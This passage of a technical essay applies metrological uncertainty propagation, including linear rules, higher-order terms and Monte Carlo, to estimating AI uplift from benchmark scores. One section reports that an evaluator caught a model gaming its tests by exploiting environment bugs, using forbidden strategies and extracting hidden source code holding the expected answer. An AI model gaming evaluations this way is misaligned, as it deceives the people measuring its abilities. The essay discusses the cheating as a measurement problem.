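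The right formula also depends on which tasks the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar questions. The usual standard error gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. In the running example, S is a generalized accuracy because whoever misuses the system will not be attempting the benchmark's hundred tasks.

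Separate inputs can also be related, and the Supplement explicitly treats only one joint distribution, the multivariate normal. Suppose a threat requires skill at both writing malware and finding weaknesses in networks, and the analyst has a benchmark score for each. Both scores were measured with the same scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. Each score has a sampling uncertainty of 0.05, and the scaffold adds a shared error with a standard uncertainty of 0.05, so the correlation between the scores is 0.5. The chance that both true values lie more than two standard uncertainties above their estimates is about 1 in 250, but an analyst who treated the scores as independent would calculate 1 in 1,900.

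OIML's edition mentions that rewriting the dependent inputs in terms of independent ones avoids the need for a joint distribution. Here that means treating the scaffold error as a separate input, drawing it once, and adding it to both scores.

Extra tasks can't remove a shared error of this kind. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of model, task and scaffold in 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks of AI agents. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. Reliability was at least 0.935 on every benchmark for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for models considered apart from their scaffolds. Part of the error variance is the variance from the interaction between model and scaffold, divided by the number of scaffolds. Adding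 tasks doesn't change that term, and even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097.

Those figures concern rankings. A scaffold that raises every model's score by ten points leaves a ranking unchanged, so Hardy and colleagues rightly leave such effects out of the ranking error. But a score-to-uplift model takes the score itself as input, and that input shifts by the full ten points.

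### A handful of runs

Agents often get different results when they attempt the same task twice. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even with the models' sampling temperature set to zero. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues implies that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs and a gain of 1 point about 36.

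Few evaluators run an expensive test many times. Suppose they run it n times and the scores have standard deviation s. The standard error of the average score is s/√n, but s is itself an estimate, and with few runs it can easily be much too small. The Supplement therefore assigns the score a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the bell curve. Its standard deviation is s/√n multiplied by √((n − 1)/(n − 3)).

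| Runs | Factor on s/√n | Half-width of 95% interval, in units of s/√n | Chance of lying more than 3 s/√n above the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no finite value | 4.30 | 4.8% |
| 4 | 1.73 | 3.18 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 1.41 | 2.78 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 1.13 | 2.26 | 0.75% |
| Normal distribution | 1 | 1.96 | 0.13% |

For three runs the variance is infinite, and for two runs even the mean doesn't exist, but a coverage interval exists in both cases. The original GUM instead keeps s/√n as the standard uncertainty and attaches the degrees of freedom as a measure of its reliability. Two analysts, each following a different one of the two documents, can therefore report different standard uncertainties from the same five runs.

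Having only three runs is not unusual. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, a Gemini model scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70 on three attempts at one expense-reimbursement task. The average is 0.30 and s/√n is 0.20, so the t-distribution gives a 95% interval from −0.56 to 1.16. Scores must lie between 0 and 1, so the interval covers every possible score and some impossible ones. The t-distribution's infinite variance is also an artefact, because no quantity confined to that range can have a standard deviation above 0.5. The t-distribution assumes normally distributed readings, and these evidently aren't. A distribution confined to values between 0 and 1 would remove the impossible scores and the infinite variance, but it would still be very wide, so it would be better to do more runs.

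Repeating a benchmark also doesn't show how the score would change with different tasks. Five runs of the same hundred tasks might agree to within a percentage point, but the sampling uncertainty in the running example would still be 0.05.

Sparse data can cause especially large errors when they feed into a steep formula. One common measure of reliability is the chance that a system succeeds on all of k attempts at a task, which is pᵏ if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. If a system succeeds five times out of five, its observed rate is 1, and the formula gives a 100% chance of succeeding on all of 60 attempts. If the true rate is 0.95, the correct figure is 4.6%. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) compares this direct approach with one that first uses all the tasks together to estimate how success rates are distributed. With ten trials per task, the second approach cut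 the average error for 60 attempts from 11.95 to 4.89 percentage points. It had no general advantage when k was no larger than the number of trials, because the direct approach then needs no extrapolation, and the direct approach did better on two of the datasets.

### Losses with heavy tails

The last input is the loss from a successful attack. Most cyberattacks cost their victims fairly little, but a few cost an enormous amount, so the mean loss can depend heavily on events missing from the records. For a non-negative quantity with a known estimate, the Supplement's table lists only the exponential distribution, whose tail is too thin for these losses. Two other distributions are commonly used instead.

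A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm has a normal distribution. A lognormal distribution is plausible for the loss when the loss is a product of many independent factors, such as the number of machines infected, the hours each is down and the cost per hour. If the logarithm has standard deviation σ, the mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median. This ratio is 1.6 when σ = 1 and 7.4 when σ = 2. The mean and variance are always finite.

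A Pareto distribution has a tail that follows a power law,

Pr(X > x) = (m/x)^α for x ≥ m,

where m is the smallest possible loss and α, the tail index, sets how quickly large losses become rare. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^α, whether x is a thousand dollars or a billion. The mean is αm/(α − 1) if α is above 1 and infinite otherwise, and the variance is finite only if α is above 2.

The table compares three distributions with the same median loss of $1 million. The lognormal has σ = 1 and the Pareto has α = 1.5.

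| Distribution | Mean ($ million) | Standard deviation ($ million) | Chance of a loss above $10 million | Chance of a loss above $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| Lognormal | 1.65 | 2.16 | 1 in 94 | 1 in 490,000 |
| Pareto | 1.89 | infinite | 1 in 63 | 1 in 2,000 |

Fifty recorded losses would hardly distinguish the lognormal from the Pareto, because the two give similar probabilities of exceeding losses up to ten times the median. Their probabilities of exceeding a hundred times the median differ by a factor of about 240. Lowering the Pareto index α from 1.5 to 1.1 with the median unchanged raises the mean from $1.9 million to $5.9 million. An analyst could cut the tail off at some largest conceivable loss, which makes every moment finite, but if α is near or below 1, the mean then depends mainly on the cutoff. Heavy tails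 also make simulated averages converge slowly.

### When the doubt is about what was measured

Measures of ability can also have heavy tails. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gives an estimate of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The upper limit is 2.16 times the estimate, and the estimate is 2.16 times the lower limit, so a lognormal distribution with σ = 0.39 describes the range well.

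GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, was much harder to describe. In June, METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours and a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. If the attempts count as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. If METR discards them, it is about 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

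The upper limit of that last interval is more than five years of full-time work, because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The interval is lopsided even on a logarithmic scale, with the lower limit 5.5 times below the estimate and the upper limit about 160 times above it. A lognormal distribution with a median of 71 hours would put the upper limit at about 390 hours if it matched the lower limit, and would have a mean near 2,000 hours if it matched the upper one. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust, and an analyst who needs one as an input should not assume that a two-parameter distribution captures its uncertainty.

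The three estimates differ because they use different definitions of success. Sampling error doesn't explain the gap, since 270 hours lies far outside the interval around 11.3 hours. More tasks would narrow each interval without bringing the estimates together. Averaging the three as if they were repeated readings would be a mistake, because they measure different things. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do long, honest software work should count cheating as failure, but for someone worried about break-ins, skill at finding holes in a test environment is part of the relevant ability.

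ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, provides a second example. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same games. The scores differ because each came from a different harness, or scaffold. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, so the model doesn't have to depend on its notes.

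The two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, but the gap remains when the settings match. At the "high" setting, the Standard score was 54.8% and the Provider Adapter score was 99.9%. Across all six settings, the Standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the Provider Adapter score only from 96.7% to 99.9%. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter as a test of what a model does with the features its developer built for it. If an uplift curve had its threshold at 80%, the choice between these two reasonable tests would determine whether the estimate was near zero or near the maximum, and the binomial uncertainty of either score would hardly matter.

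### Errors that mostly go one way

Elicitation means giving a model tools, instructions and computing power to draw out what it can do. When evaluators do too little of it, the model scores below its ability. Better elicitation can't give a model an ability it lacks, so this error only lowers the score.

The error can be large. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of a long history. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but scores also rose in ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra.

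Computing budgets have a similar effect. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, varying how much text they could generate and how often they could submit an answer. Larger budgets substantially improved results in several domains, including cybersecurity. They also found that tests with a fixed budget can understate ability by more as models advance. An allowance for this understatement based on last year's models may therefore be too small for this year's.

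A symmetric distribution around the measured score gives equal weight to the possibility that the evaluators drew out too much ability and the possibility that they drew out too little. A better formulation splits the input in two,

S = M + D,

where M is what the system would score in the long run with the evaluators' set-up, and D is the shortfall, which can't be negative. If the analyst has only a rough estimate of D, the Supplement's assignment for such a quantity is the exponential distribution.

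Suppose M has the example's normal distribution, with mean 0.45 and standard uncertainty 0.05, and D has a mean of 0.05. The chance that S exceeds the threshold at 0.60 is 8.2%. Ignoring the shortfall would give 0.13%, and treating it as a symmetric error centred on zero, with the same standard deviation as D, would give 1.7%. Most of the difference between 1.7% and 8.2% arises because the one-sided error raises the mean from 0.45 to 0.50, whereas a symmetric error only widens the distribution. The mean of 0.05 for D is invented, and it is small compared with the 25 points that OpenAI gained from two settings.

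Other errors, such as cheating that graders miss, push scores up, so the total error need not be one-sided even though the elicitation error is. Giving each source of error its own input is safer than choosing one skewed distribution for the total.

Whether D belongs in the model depends on the actors and on how the analyst drew the curve. A well-funded group can build a better scaffold than the evaluators did, but a novice may get less out of the system than the evaluators did. If the experts who placed the threshold at 0.60 were thinking of scores from the same weak set-up, the threshold already accounts for the shortfall, and adding D to the score would count it twice.

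## Testing whether the linear rule can be used

Once the analyst has a model and distributions for its inputs, the law of propagation is the quickest way to get an uncertainty for the uplift estimate. It needs only an estimate and a standard uncertainty for each input, plus the slope of the model, and can be worked out by hand in a few minutes. But it treats the model as a straight line and ignores the shapes of the input distributions. *Propagation of distributions by a Monte Carlo method* (2009), from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, therefore describes the GUM's procedure as an approximate way of sending whole distributions through a model. The quality of the approximation depends mainly on how much the model curves over the values the inputs might have.

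### Where the law comes from

Take a model with one input X, whose best estimate is x. A first-order Taylor series replaces the curve with its tangent at x:

f(X) ≈ f(x) + c(X − x).

Here c is the slope of f at x, which the GUM calls the sensitivity coefficient. Because x is the mean of X, X − x has a mean of zero, so the mean of the right-hand side is f(x), which we take as the estimate y. Adding a constant to a quantity doesn't change its standard deviation, and multiplying it by c multiplies its standard deviation by |c|, so u(y) = |c| u(x).

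With several inputs, the tangent becomes a flat surface:

f(X₁, …, X_N) ≈ f(x₁, …, x_N) + c₁(X₁ − x₁) + … + c_N(X_N − x_N).

Each cᵢ is now a partial derivative, the slope when only Xᵢ moves, with all inputs at their best estimates. The variances of independent quantities add, so for independent inputs

u²(y) = c₁²u²(x₁) + … + c_N²u²(x_N).

If the inputs are related, the variance of the sum also contains a cross term for every pair of inputs. The full law is

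u²(y) = Σ cᵢ²u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢcⱼrᵢⱼu(xᵢ)u(xⱼ),

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between Xᵢ and Xⱼ, and the second sum covers each pair once.

The two benchmark scores with a shared scaffold error each have a total standard uncertainty of 0.071, and their correlation is 0.5. For their average, both sensitivity coefficients are ½, so the cross term is positive. Ignoring the correlation would give u = 0.050, but the full law gives 0.061. For their difference, the coefficients are 1 and −1. The shared error cancels in the subtraction, so the cross term is negative and lowers u from 0.100 to 0.071.

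If the model is linear, its tangent is the model itself, so the law of propagation of uncertainty gives the correct standard uncertainty whatever distributions the inputs have. A coverage interval also requires assuming that the output is normally distributed. The 95% interval is then y ± 1.96u(y), or a wider one from a t-distribution if some input uncertainties come from only a few readings.

### The rule on the threshold curve

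For the logistic curve in the running example, the slope is f(1 − f)/w. At the best estimate of 0.45, this is 0.00055 × 0.99945 / 0.02 = 0.028. Multiplying by u(S) = 0.05 gives u = 0.0014. The table repeats the calculation for a second system that scores 0.60, exactly at the threshold, with the same uncertainty.

| | S estimated at 0.45 | S estimated at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.028 | 12.5 |
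| Estimate of the output | 0.00055 | 0.50 |
| Standard uncertainty | 0.0014 | 0.625 |
| 95% interval | −0.0022 to 0.0033 | −0.7 to 1.7 |
| Probability on impossible values | 34% | 42% |

Both intervals include impossible values, since the output can't be below 0 or above 1.

For the system on the threshold, the linear rule gives a standard uncertainty of 0.625, which is obviously wrong because a quantity between 0 and 1 can have a standard uncertainty of at most 0.5. The exact value is 0.34, so the linear rule overstates the uncertainty by a factor of 1.8. The error grows as the threshold narrows. With w = 0.002, the linear rule would give 6.25, which is 13 times the exact value.

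The result at 0.45 is more likely to mislead because it looks reasonable. An analyst could cut the interval off at zero and report a 97.5% probability that users get at most 0.33% of the possible uplift. The chance that they get more is actually 24%, because the curve passes 0.0033 at S = 0.486, only 0.7 standard uncertainties above the estimate. The exact mean of the output is 0.0083, 15 times the linear figure, and its exact standard deviation is 0.038, 27 times the linear figure.

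Both errors arise because the tangent stays close to the curve for only a short distance. At 0.45, the tangent is nearly flat and does not follow the curve as it rises to the right. At 0.60, it is very steep and does not follow the curve as it levels off on both sides.

### How far second-order terms help

The obvious repair is to keep more of the Taylor series. Bich, in his case for amending the GUM, sets out the next terms for the estimate and for the standard uncertainty. For one input with a normal distribution, they reduce to

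y = f(x) + ½f″u²(x),

u²(y) = (f′)²u²(x) + [½(f″)² + f′f‴]u⁴(x),

where f′, f″ and f‴ are the first, second and third derivatives at x. The term added to the estimate is the mean effect of curvature, which lifts the mean above f(x) where the curve bends upwards.

At 0.45, the second derivative is 1.38 and the third is 68.8. The estimate rises from 0.00055 to 0.0023, and the standard uncertainty from 0.0014 to 0.0044. Both move in the right direction, but the estimate is still too low by a factor of 3.6, and the standard uncertainty by a factor of nearly 9. The correction to the estimate is three times the original estimate, and the correction to the variance is nine times the original variance. With corrections this large, there is no reason to expect the later terms to be small.

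The higher-order terms aren't small, and including them doesn't solve the problem. Adding the terms up to the tenth derivative raises the mean to 0.0102, above the exact 0.0083. Further terms lower it to 0.0044 by the sixteenth derivative, and it never converges. The Taylor series of this curve around 0.45 converges only for scores within 0.163 of that point. A normal distribution for S puts a little probability outside that range, and the outputs there are too large to neglect.

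At 0.60, the second-order formula gives a negative variance, which is impossible. The curve has no curvature at its midpoint, so the estimate correctly stays at 0.50. But the third derivative is −15,625, which makes the variance 0.39 − 1.22 = −0.83.

Unlike the linear rule, the second-order terms also depend on the shape of the input distribution. *The relevance of using a monte carlo method to evaluate uncertainty* (Sousa, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2007) derives these terms for symmetric distributions in general. The formula contains the mean of (X − x)⁴, which is 3u⁴ for a normal distribution and 1.8u⁴ for a rectangular one. If S had a rectangular distribution with the same standard uncertainty of 0.05, the second-order result at 0.45 would be 0.0034 instead of 0.0044.

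The extra derivatives are also laborious to work out for a complicated model, and Sousa and colleagues describe them as the main deterrent to using the method. Wang and Iyer (2005), in *On Higher Order Corrections for Propagating Uncertainties*, provide a program that finds the derivatives symbolically. But the GUM has no second-order formula for the standard uncertainty when the inputs are correlated.

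### Supplement 1's conditions, and a curve that seems to meet them

Clause 5.8.1 of Supplement 1 lists the conditions under which the law of propagation is valid for a nonlinear model. In OIML's edition they amount to this:

- The model has continuous first derivatives in the neighbourhood of the best estimates.
- The same is true of every higher derivative that the analyst uses.
- The inputs that appear in significant higher-order terms are independent.
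- Those inputs have normal distributions.
- The terms that the analyst leaves out are negligible.

The original GUM required only that the distributions be symmetric, which was later corrected to normal. Symmetry is not enough because symmetric distributions with the same standard uncertainty u can have different fourth central moments, such as 3u⁴ for a normal distribution and 1.8u⁴ for a uniform one.

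The logistic curve easily meets the first four conditions, since it is smooth everywhere and has one normally distributed input. The linear rule fails at 0.45 and 0.60 only because the omitted terms are not negligible there, so the analyst has to check that condition properly.

The check can go wrong when the model is a hard step at 0.60. The curve is flat at the best estimate of 0.45, so every derivative there is zero. The linear rule therefore gives an estimate of 0 with a standard uncertainty of 0, and adding second-order or higher terms changes neither number. An analyst who checks the conditions at 0.45 will find that all the derivatives exist and that every omitted term is zero. The model therefore seems to meet all five conditions, and the analyst would conclude that users certainly get no uplift.

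S has a 1 in 740 chance of exceeding 0.60, so the output has an exact mean of 0.00135 and a standard deviation of 0.037. The logistic curve gives almost the same standard deviation, but the linear rule gives zero.

This failure can occur even without an infinitely steep jump. A logistic curve with w = 0.005 has derivatives of every order at every score. At 0.45, the linear standard uncertainty and both second-order corrections are below one part in ten billion, so an analyst judging by absolute size would call them negligible, yet the exact mean is 0.0016.

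The problem is the word "neighbourhood". In calculus, a neighbourhood of 0.45 can be arbitrarily small, such as the scores from 0.449 to 0.451. Derivatives at 0.45 depend only on the curve's values in such an interval, but the distribution of the output depends on the curve at every score S might have. The conditions can therefore prevent misuse of the linear rule only if the neighbourhood is the whole region that carries appreciable probability. The hard step then fails the first condition, because that region includes 0.60, where the curve is discontinuous.

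How far the region must extend depends on how much uncertainty an undetected step could add. Suppose the output lies between 0 and 1, and the input has probability q of lying beyond some point. A full step in the output at that point produces a standard uncertainty of about √q.

| Distance from the estimate to the step | Probability beyond it, q | Standard uncertainty the step produces |
|---|---|---|
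| 2u | 2.3% | 0.15 |
| 3u | 0.13% | 0.037 |
| 4u | 0.003% | 0.0056 |
| 5u | 0.00003% | 0.0005 |

The linear rule gave 0.0014 for the logistic curve at 0.45. To trust a figure that small, the analyst would have to know that the curve stays nearly flat up to a score of about 0.70, almost five standard uncertainties above the estimate. The probabilities in the table assume a normal distribution, and with heavier tails the analyst would have to check the curve even further from the estimate.

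### The same failures in ordinary measurements

Metrologists run into these problems with models far simpler than an uplift curve. The GUM's procedure fails in three worked examples in OIML's edition of Supplement 1, each time for a different reason.

The comparison-loss example concerns the calibration of a microwave power meter. The meter loses a small fraction of the incoming power to reflection. This fraction is X₁² + X₂², where X₁ and X₂ are the two components of the meter's reflection coefficient. Each component has a standard uncertainty of 0.005, and the best estimate of X₂ is zero. The table gives results for three estimates of X₁, with all outputs in millionths.

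| Estimate of X₁ | Linear estimate | Exact mean | Linear u | Exact u | Linear 95% interval | Shortest 95% interval from Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 150 |
| 0.010 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 112 | −96 to 296 | 0 to 367 |
| 0.050 | 2,500 | 2,550 | 500 | 502 | 1,520 to 3,480 | 1,590 to 3,543 |

When both estimates are zero, the model function is at its minimum. Its slope there is zero in every direction, so the linear rule gives an uncertainty of zero. As the estimate of X₁ moves away from zero, the slope grows, the curvature matters less, and the linear rule gives good results.

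Where the loss is at its minimum, second-order terms give the right standard uncertainty, 50 millionths, and the correction to the estimate that Bich describes would also give the right mean. The interval is still wrong, because the exact distribution is highest at zero and falls exponentially from there, so no normal distribution fits it well. OIML's edition leaves the estimate at zero, which gives an interval from −98 to 98 and puts half the probability on negative losses. Correcting the estimate would move the interval to about −48 to 148, which still includes negative losses. The model's derivatives beyond the second are all zero, so there are no higher-order terms to add.

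Engineers hope for an estimate of zero, because it indicates a well-matched meter. The Supplement warns that someone might test uncertainty software on meters with larger reflections, get good results, and then accept bad results for a meter near zero without noticing. A similar mistake is possible with uplift. For a system that scores 0.20, the threshold is eight standard uncertainties away, and both the linear and the exact results are practically zero. An analyst who sees them agree could wrongly conclude that the linear rule suits this curve, and then apply it to a system that scores 0.45.

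The mass-calibration example has a different kind of blind spot. A laboratory compares a 100 g weight with a reference weight on a balance. Air buoys up both weights, and the correction for buoyancy is proportional to

(ρₐ − 1.2)(1/ρ_W − 1/ρ_R),

where ρₐ is the density of the air in kilograms per cubic metre, and ρ_W and ρ_R are the densities of the two weights. The best estimate of ρₐ is 1.2, and the best estimates of ρ_W and ρ_R are equal, so both brackets are zero. Changing any one density on its own leaves the product at zero. All three densities therefore have sensitivity coefficients of zero, and the linear rule ignores their uncertainties.

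If the air and the weight both differ from their estimates, though, the product isn't zero. The linear rule gives a standard uncertainty of 0.0539 mg, all of it from the two mass readings, whereas the Monte Carlo method gives 0.0754 mg. The missing contribution is about 0.052 mg, nearly as large as the linear rule's entire result. Second-order terms include such products, and adding them here gives 0.0750 mg, close to the Monte Carlo value.

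Sousa and colleagues reworked this example and said its uncertainty for the weight's density was perhaps unrealistically high. They also used figures from TAP Air Portugal's calibration laboratory, where the density limits were a tenth as wide. The missing term shrinks roughly in proportion, to about 0.005 mg, and the linear and Monte Carlo results were comparable. A defect in the linear rule may therefore not matter if the uncertainties are small enough.

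Uplift models also contain products. If uplift is (P₁ − P₀)f(S), its sensitivity coefficient for the ceiling P₁ is f(S). This is only 0.00055 at the best estimate of S, so the linear rule gives the ceiling almost no influence. If S is really 0.55, two standard uncertainties higher, the coefficient is 0.076, which is 137 times as large.

The remaining example has a linear model, the sum of four independent inputs with rectangular distributions centred on zero. Three of them have a standard uncertainty of 1 and the fourth has a standard uncertainty of 10. The law of propagation correctly gives a standard uncertainty of √103 ≈ 10.1 for the sum. The 95% interval is ±19.9 assuming a normal distribution, but ±17.0 according to the Monte Carlo method. They differ because the wide input dominates the sum, which therefore has a nearly rectangular distribution with hardly any tails. When all four inputs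 have a standard uncertainty of 1, their sum is close to a normal distribution, and the two intervals are ±3.92 and ±3.88.

Here the error is only 17%, on the cautious side. The same kind of error could occur if the ceiling P₁, which is limited to values between 0.2 and 0.8, dominated the result. A normal interval for P₁ would run from 0.16 to 0.84, beyond those limits, while the correct interval runs from 0.215 to 0.785.

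### A quick test

The linear rule assumes a constant slope. The analyst can check this without running a simulation, by calculating the slope at the best estimate and at two standard uncertainties above and below it.

| Curve and estimate | Slope 2u below | Slope at the estimate | Slope 2u above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, w = 0.02, S = 0.45 | 0.00019 | 0.028 | 3.5 |
| Logistic, w = 0.02, S = 0.60 | 0.33 | 12.5 | 0.33 |
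| Logistic, w = 0.20, S = 0.45 | 0.87 | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| Hard step at 0.60, S = 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.45, the example's slope changes by a factor of more than 100 in each direction. At 0.60, it falls by a factor of 38 on both sides. Either change is large enough to reject the linear rule.

Knowing what error a given change produces helps in deciding how much change to tolerate. Well below its threshold, the logistic curve resembles an exponential curve, for which the errors have exact formulas.

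| Slope 2u above, relative to the slope at the estimate | Exact mean, relative to the linear estimate | Exact u, relative to the linear u |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.001 | 1.002 |
| 1.5 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

If the slope changes by less than a factor of 1.5, the linear rule is accurate to within a few per cent, and no uplift model is known that precisely. At a factor of 2, the error is about 10%, and by a factor of 5 the standard uncertainty is seriously wrong. The interval becomes inaccurate at smaller slope changes than the standard uncertainty does, because the output distribution becomes skewed.

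The third curve in the table of slopes passes the test. Its threshold is in the same place as in the original example but is ten times as wide, as might happen if actors differed greatly in the help they need. The linear rule gives an estimate of 0.321 with a standard uncertainty of 0.054, and the exact mean and standard deviation are 0.323 and 0.054. The linear interval is 0.214 to 0.428, and the exact interval is 0.224 to 0.435. So the linear rule can work on a threshold model, provided that the uncertainty in the score, u(S), is small compared with the threshold width, w. The ratio of u(S) to w is 0.25 here, compared with 2.5 in the original example.

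An analyst could also try to meet the test by measuring the score more precisely. With w = 0.02, limiting the change in slope at S = 0.45 to about 10% requires u(S) = 0.001, which would take a benchmark of about 250,000 independent tasks. Unless the model curves gently, therefore, the linear rule is mostly suited to the linear parts of an analysis, such as averaging scores, adding up hours saved, or combining the separate sources of error in S.

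The hard step also passes the quick test, because all three slopes are zero, but the linear rule fails on it. Checking out to two standard uncertainties is not enough when a rare score can produce a very large output. Calculating the output as well as the slope at three, four and five standard uncertainties fixes this. For the hard step, the output jumps from 0 to 1 at three standard uncertainties. If the output stays negligible out to five, as it does for the system that scores 0.20, even a large relative change in slope is harmless.

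With several inputs, the analyst has to move one input and recalculate the slopes for the others. In the mass calibration, the slope for the weight's density stays at zero however far that density moves, because the air density is still at its best estimate. But when the weight's density is at its lower limit of 7,000 kg/m³, the slope for air density is no longer zero, and the air's uncertainty contributes 0.10 mg.

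The slope test can't detect the problem in the four-input sum, because the slopes there are constant and the error is in the interval. To find it, the analyst needs to check whether one input supplies most of the variance and has a distribution far from normal. If so, 1.96 is the wrong factor for calculating the interval, even though the standard uncertainty may be right.

If a model is a computer program with no formula to differentiate, the analyst can estimate the slope by running it at one standard uncertainty, u, above and below the input estimate and dividing the difference in outputs by 2u. This changes the linear standard uncertainty from 0.0014 to 0.0033 at 0.45, and from 0.625 to 0.42 at 0.60. Neither result is correct, but a large difference between this slope and the derivative is another sign of curvature. A much smaller step brings the slope closer to the true derivative, which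 is less useful here, and rounding errors can exceed the difference between two nearly equal outputs.

These checks are better at ruling out the linear rule than confirming it, because the analyst may have checked too few places. OIML's edition says that confirming the conditions is typically much harder than running a Monte Carlo calculation, and it recommends doing both the linear and Monte Carlo calculations when in doubt and comparing the intervals. If they agree, the analyst may use the linear rule for that problem and for sufficiently similar ones later. With a threshold model, sharing a curve and a benchmark isn't enough to make two problems similar. A new system with a higher score is closer to the steep part of the curve, so the analyst has to test the rule again.

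## Running the Monte Carlo method of Supplement 1

In the Monte Carlo method, a computer draws a value for each input from its distribution, runs the model on those values, and records the output. It repeats this a very large number of times. The recorded outputs approximate the whole distribution of the output quantity, however steep the model is, because the method doesn't use slopes.

The June 1992 draft of the GUM stated that a nonlinear problem would generally require "a numerical approach (such as Monte Carlo calculations)" if a first-order approximation was not acceptable, according to an annex in OIML's edition of Supplement 1. The published guide mentions only "other analytical or numerical methods". Supplement 1 interprets that phrase as covering any appropriate approach, including its own.

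### The steps

1. Choose the number of trials, M.
2. Draw M values of each input from its distribution.
3. Evaluate the model for each draw, which gives M outputs.
4. Sort the outputs from smallest to largest.
5. Take the average of the outputs as the estimate and their standard deviation as the standard uncertainty.
6. Read a coverage interval off the sorted list.

To draw a score, the computer can generate a random number between 0 and 1 and find the score that has that fraction of the distribution below it. For the invented system with S estimated at 0.45, 93% of the distribution lies below 0.524, so the random number 0.93 gives a score of 0.524. Five trials might look like this.

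| Random number | Score S | Output f(S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.391 | 0.00003 |
| 0.55 | 0.456 | 0.00076 |
| 0.93 | 0.524 | 0.0217 |
| 0.31 | 0.425 | 0.00016 |
| 0.78 | 0.489 | 0.0038 |

The average output is 0.0053, and a single trial supplies 82% of it. Five trials are obviously far too few.

When the model has several inputs, each trial draws one value for each input. If inputs are related, such as two benchmark scores that share a scaffold error, their values must be drawn from a joint distribution that includes that relationship.

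The method uses random draws because they are an efficient way to calculate the output distribution, not to imitate anything random in the world. The calculation still needs a good random number generator. One widely used generator starts repeating after about two billion numbers, which is too few for some problems, according to OIML's edition. The Supplement includes an improved version that repeats only after 2¹²¹ numbers. Starting a generator from the same seed reproduces the same results, so recording the seed lets someone else check the calculation.

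### Results for the running example

The table gives results for the logistic curve with T = 0.60 and w = 0.02, assuming enough trials to make the simulation error negligible. The last row adds a second input, the amount by which weak elicitation lowers the measured score. This amount has an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05.

| Input | Estimate | Standard uncertainty | Symmetric 95% interval |
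|---|---|---|---|
| S estimated at 0.45 | 0.0083 | 0.038 | 0.000004 to 0.069 |
| S estimated at 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.007 to 0.993 |
| Measured score of 0.45 plus a shortfall | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.00002 to 0.95 |

The simulation reproduces the exact means and standard deviations for both systems, including the standard uncertainty at 0.45 that the linear rule understated 27-fold. The intervals contain only possible values, because every output came from the model.

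For the system on the threshold, the interval covers nearly the whole range, so users might get almost none of the possible uplift or almost all of it. Including the shortfall puts the system that scored 0.45 in a similar position. Its estimate is multiplied by 12, and the upper end of its interval rises from 0.069 to 0.95. Including the shortfall in the program takes one more draw per trial and one addition.

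### Why the average output is not the output at the average score

Suppose S is either 0.40 or 0.50, with equal probability. The output at the average score, 0.45, is 0.00055. The outputs at 0.40 and 0.50 are 0.000045 and 0.0067, and their average is 0.0034, about six times as much. The average is higher because the curve bends upwards here, so raising the score increases the output more than lowering the score by the same amount reduces it. Where a curve bends downwards, the average output is lower than the output at the average score. At 0.60, the logistic curve bends equally in opposite directions on the two sides, so the effects cancel.

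Running more trials doesn't remove the difference between the simulated average and the function evaluated at the mean inputs. According to OIML's edition, the simulated average approaches the mean of the function as the number of trials M grows, and for a nonlinear model these two values generally differ.

With the full normal distribution for S, most of the average comes from scores that the system probably doesn't have.

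| Score S | Probability | Share of the mean output | Share of the output's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 84% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 13.6% | 35% | 4% |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | 2.1% | 44% | 53% |
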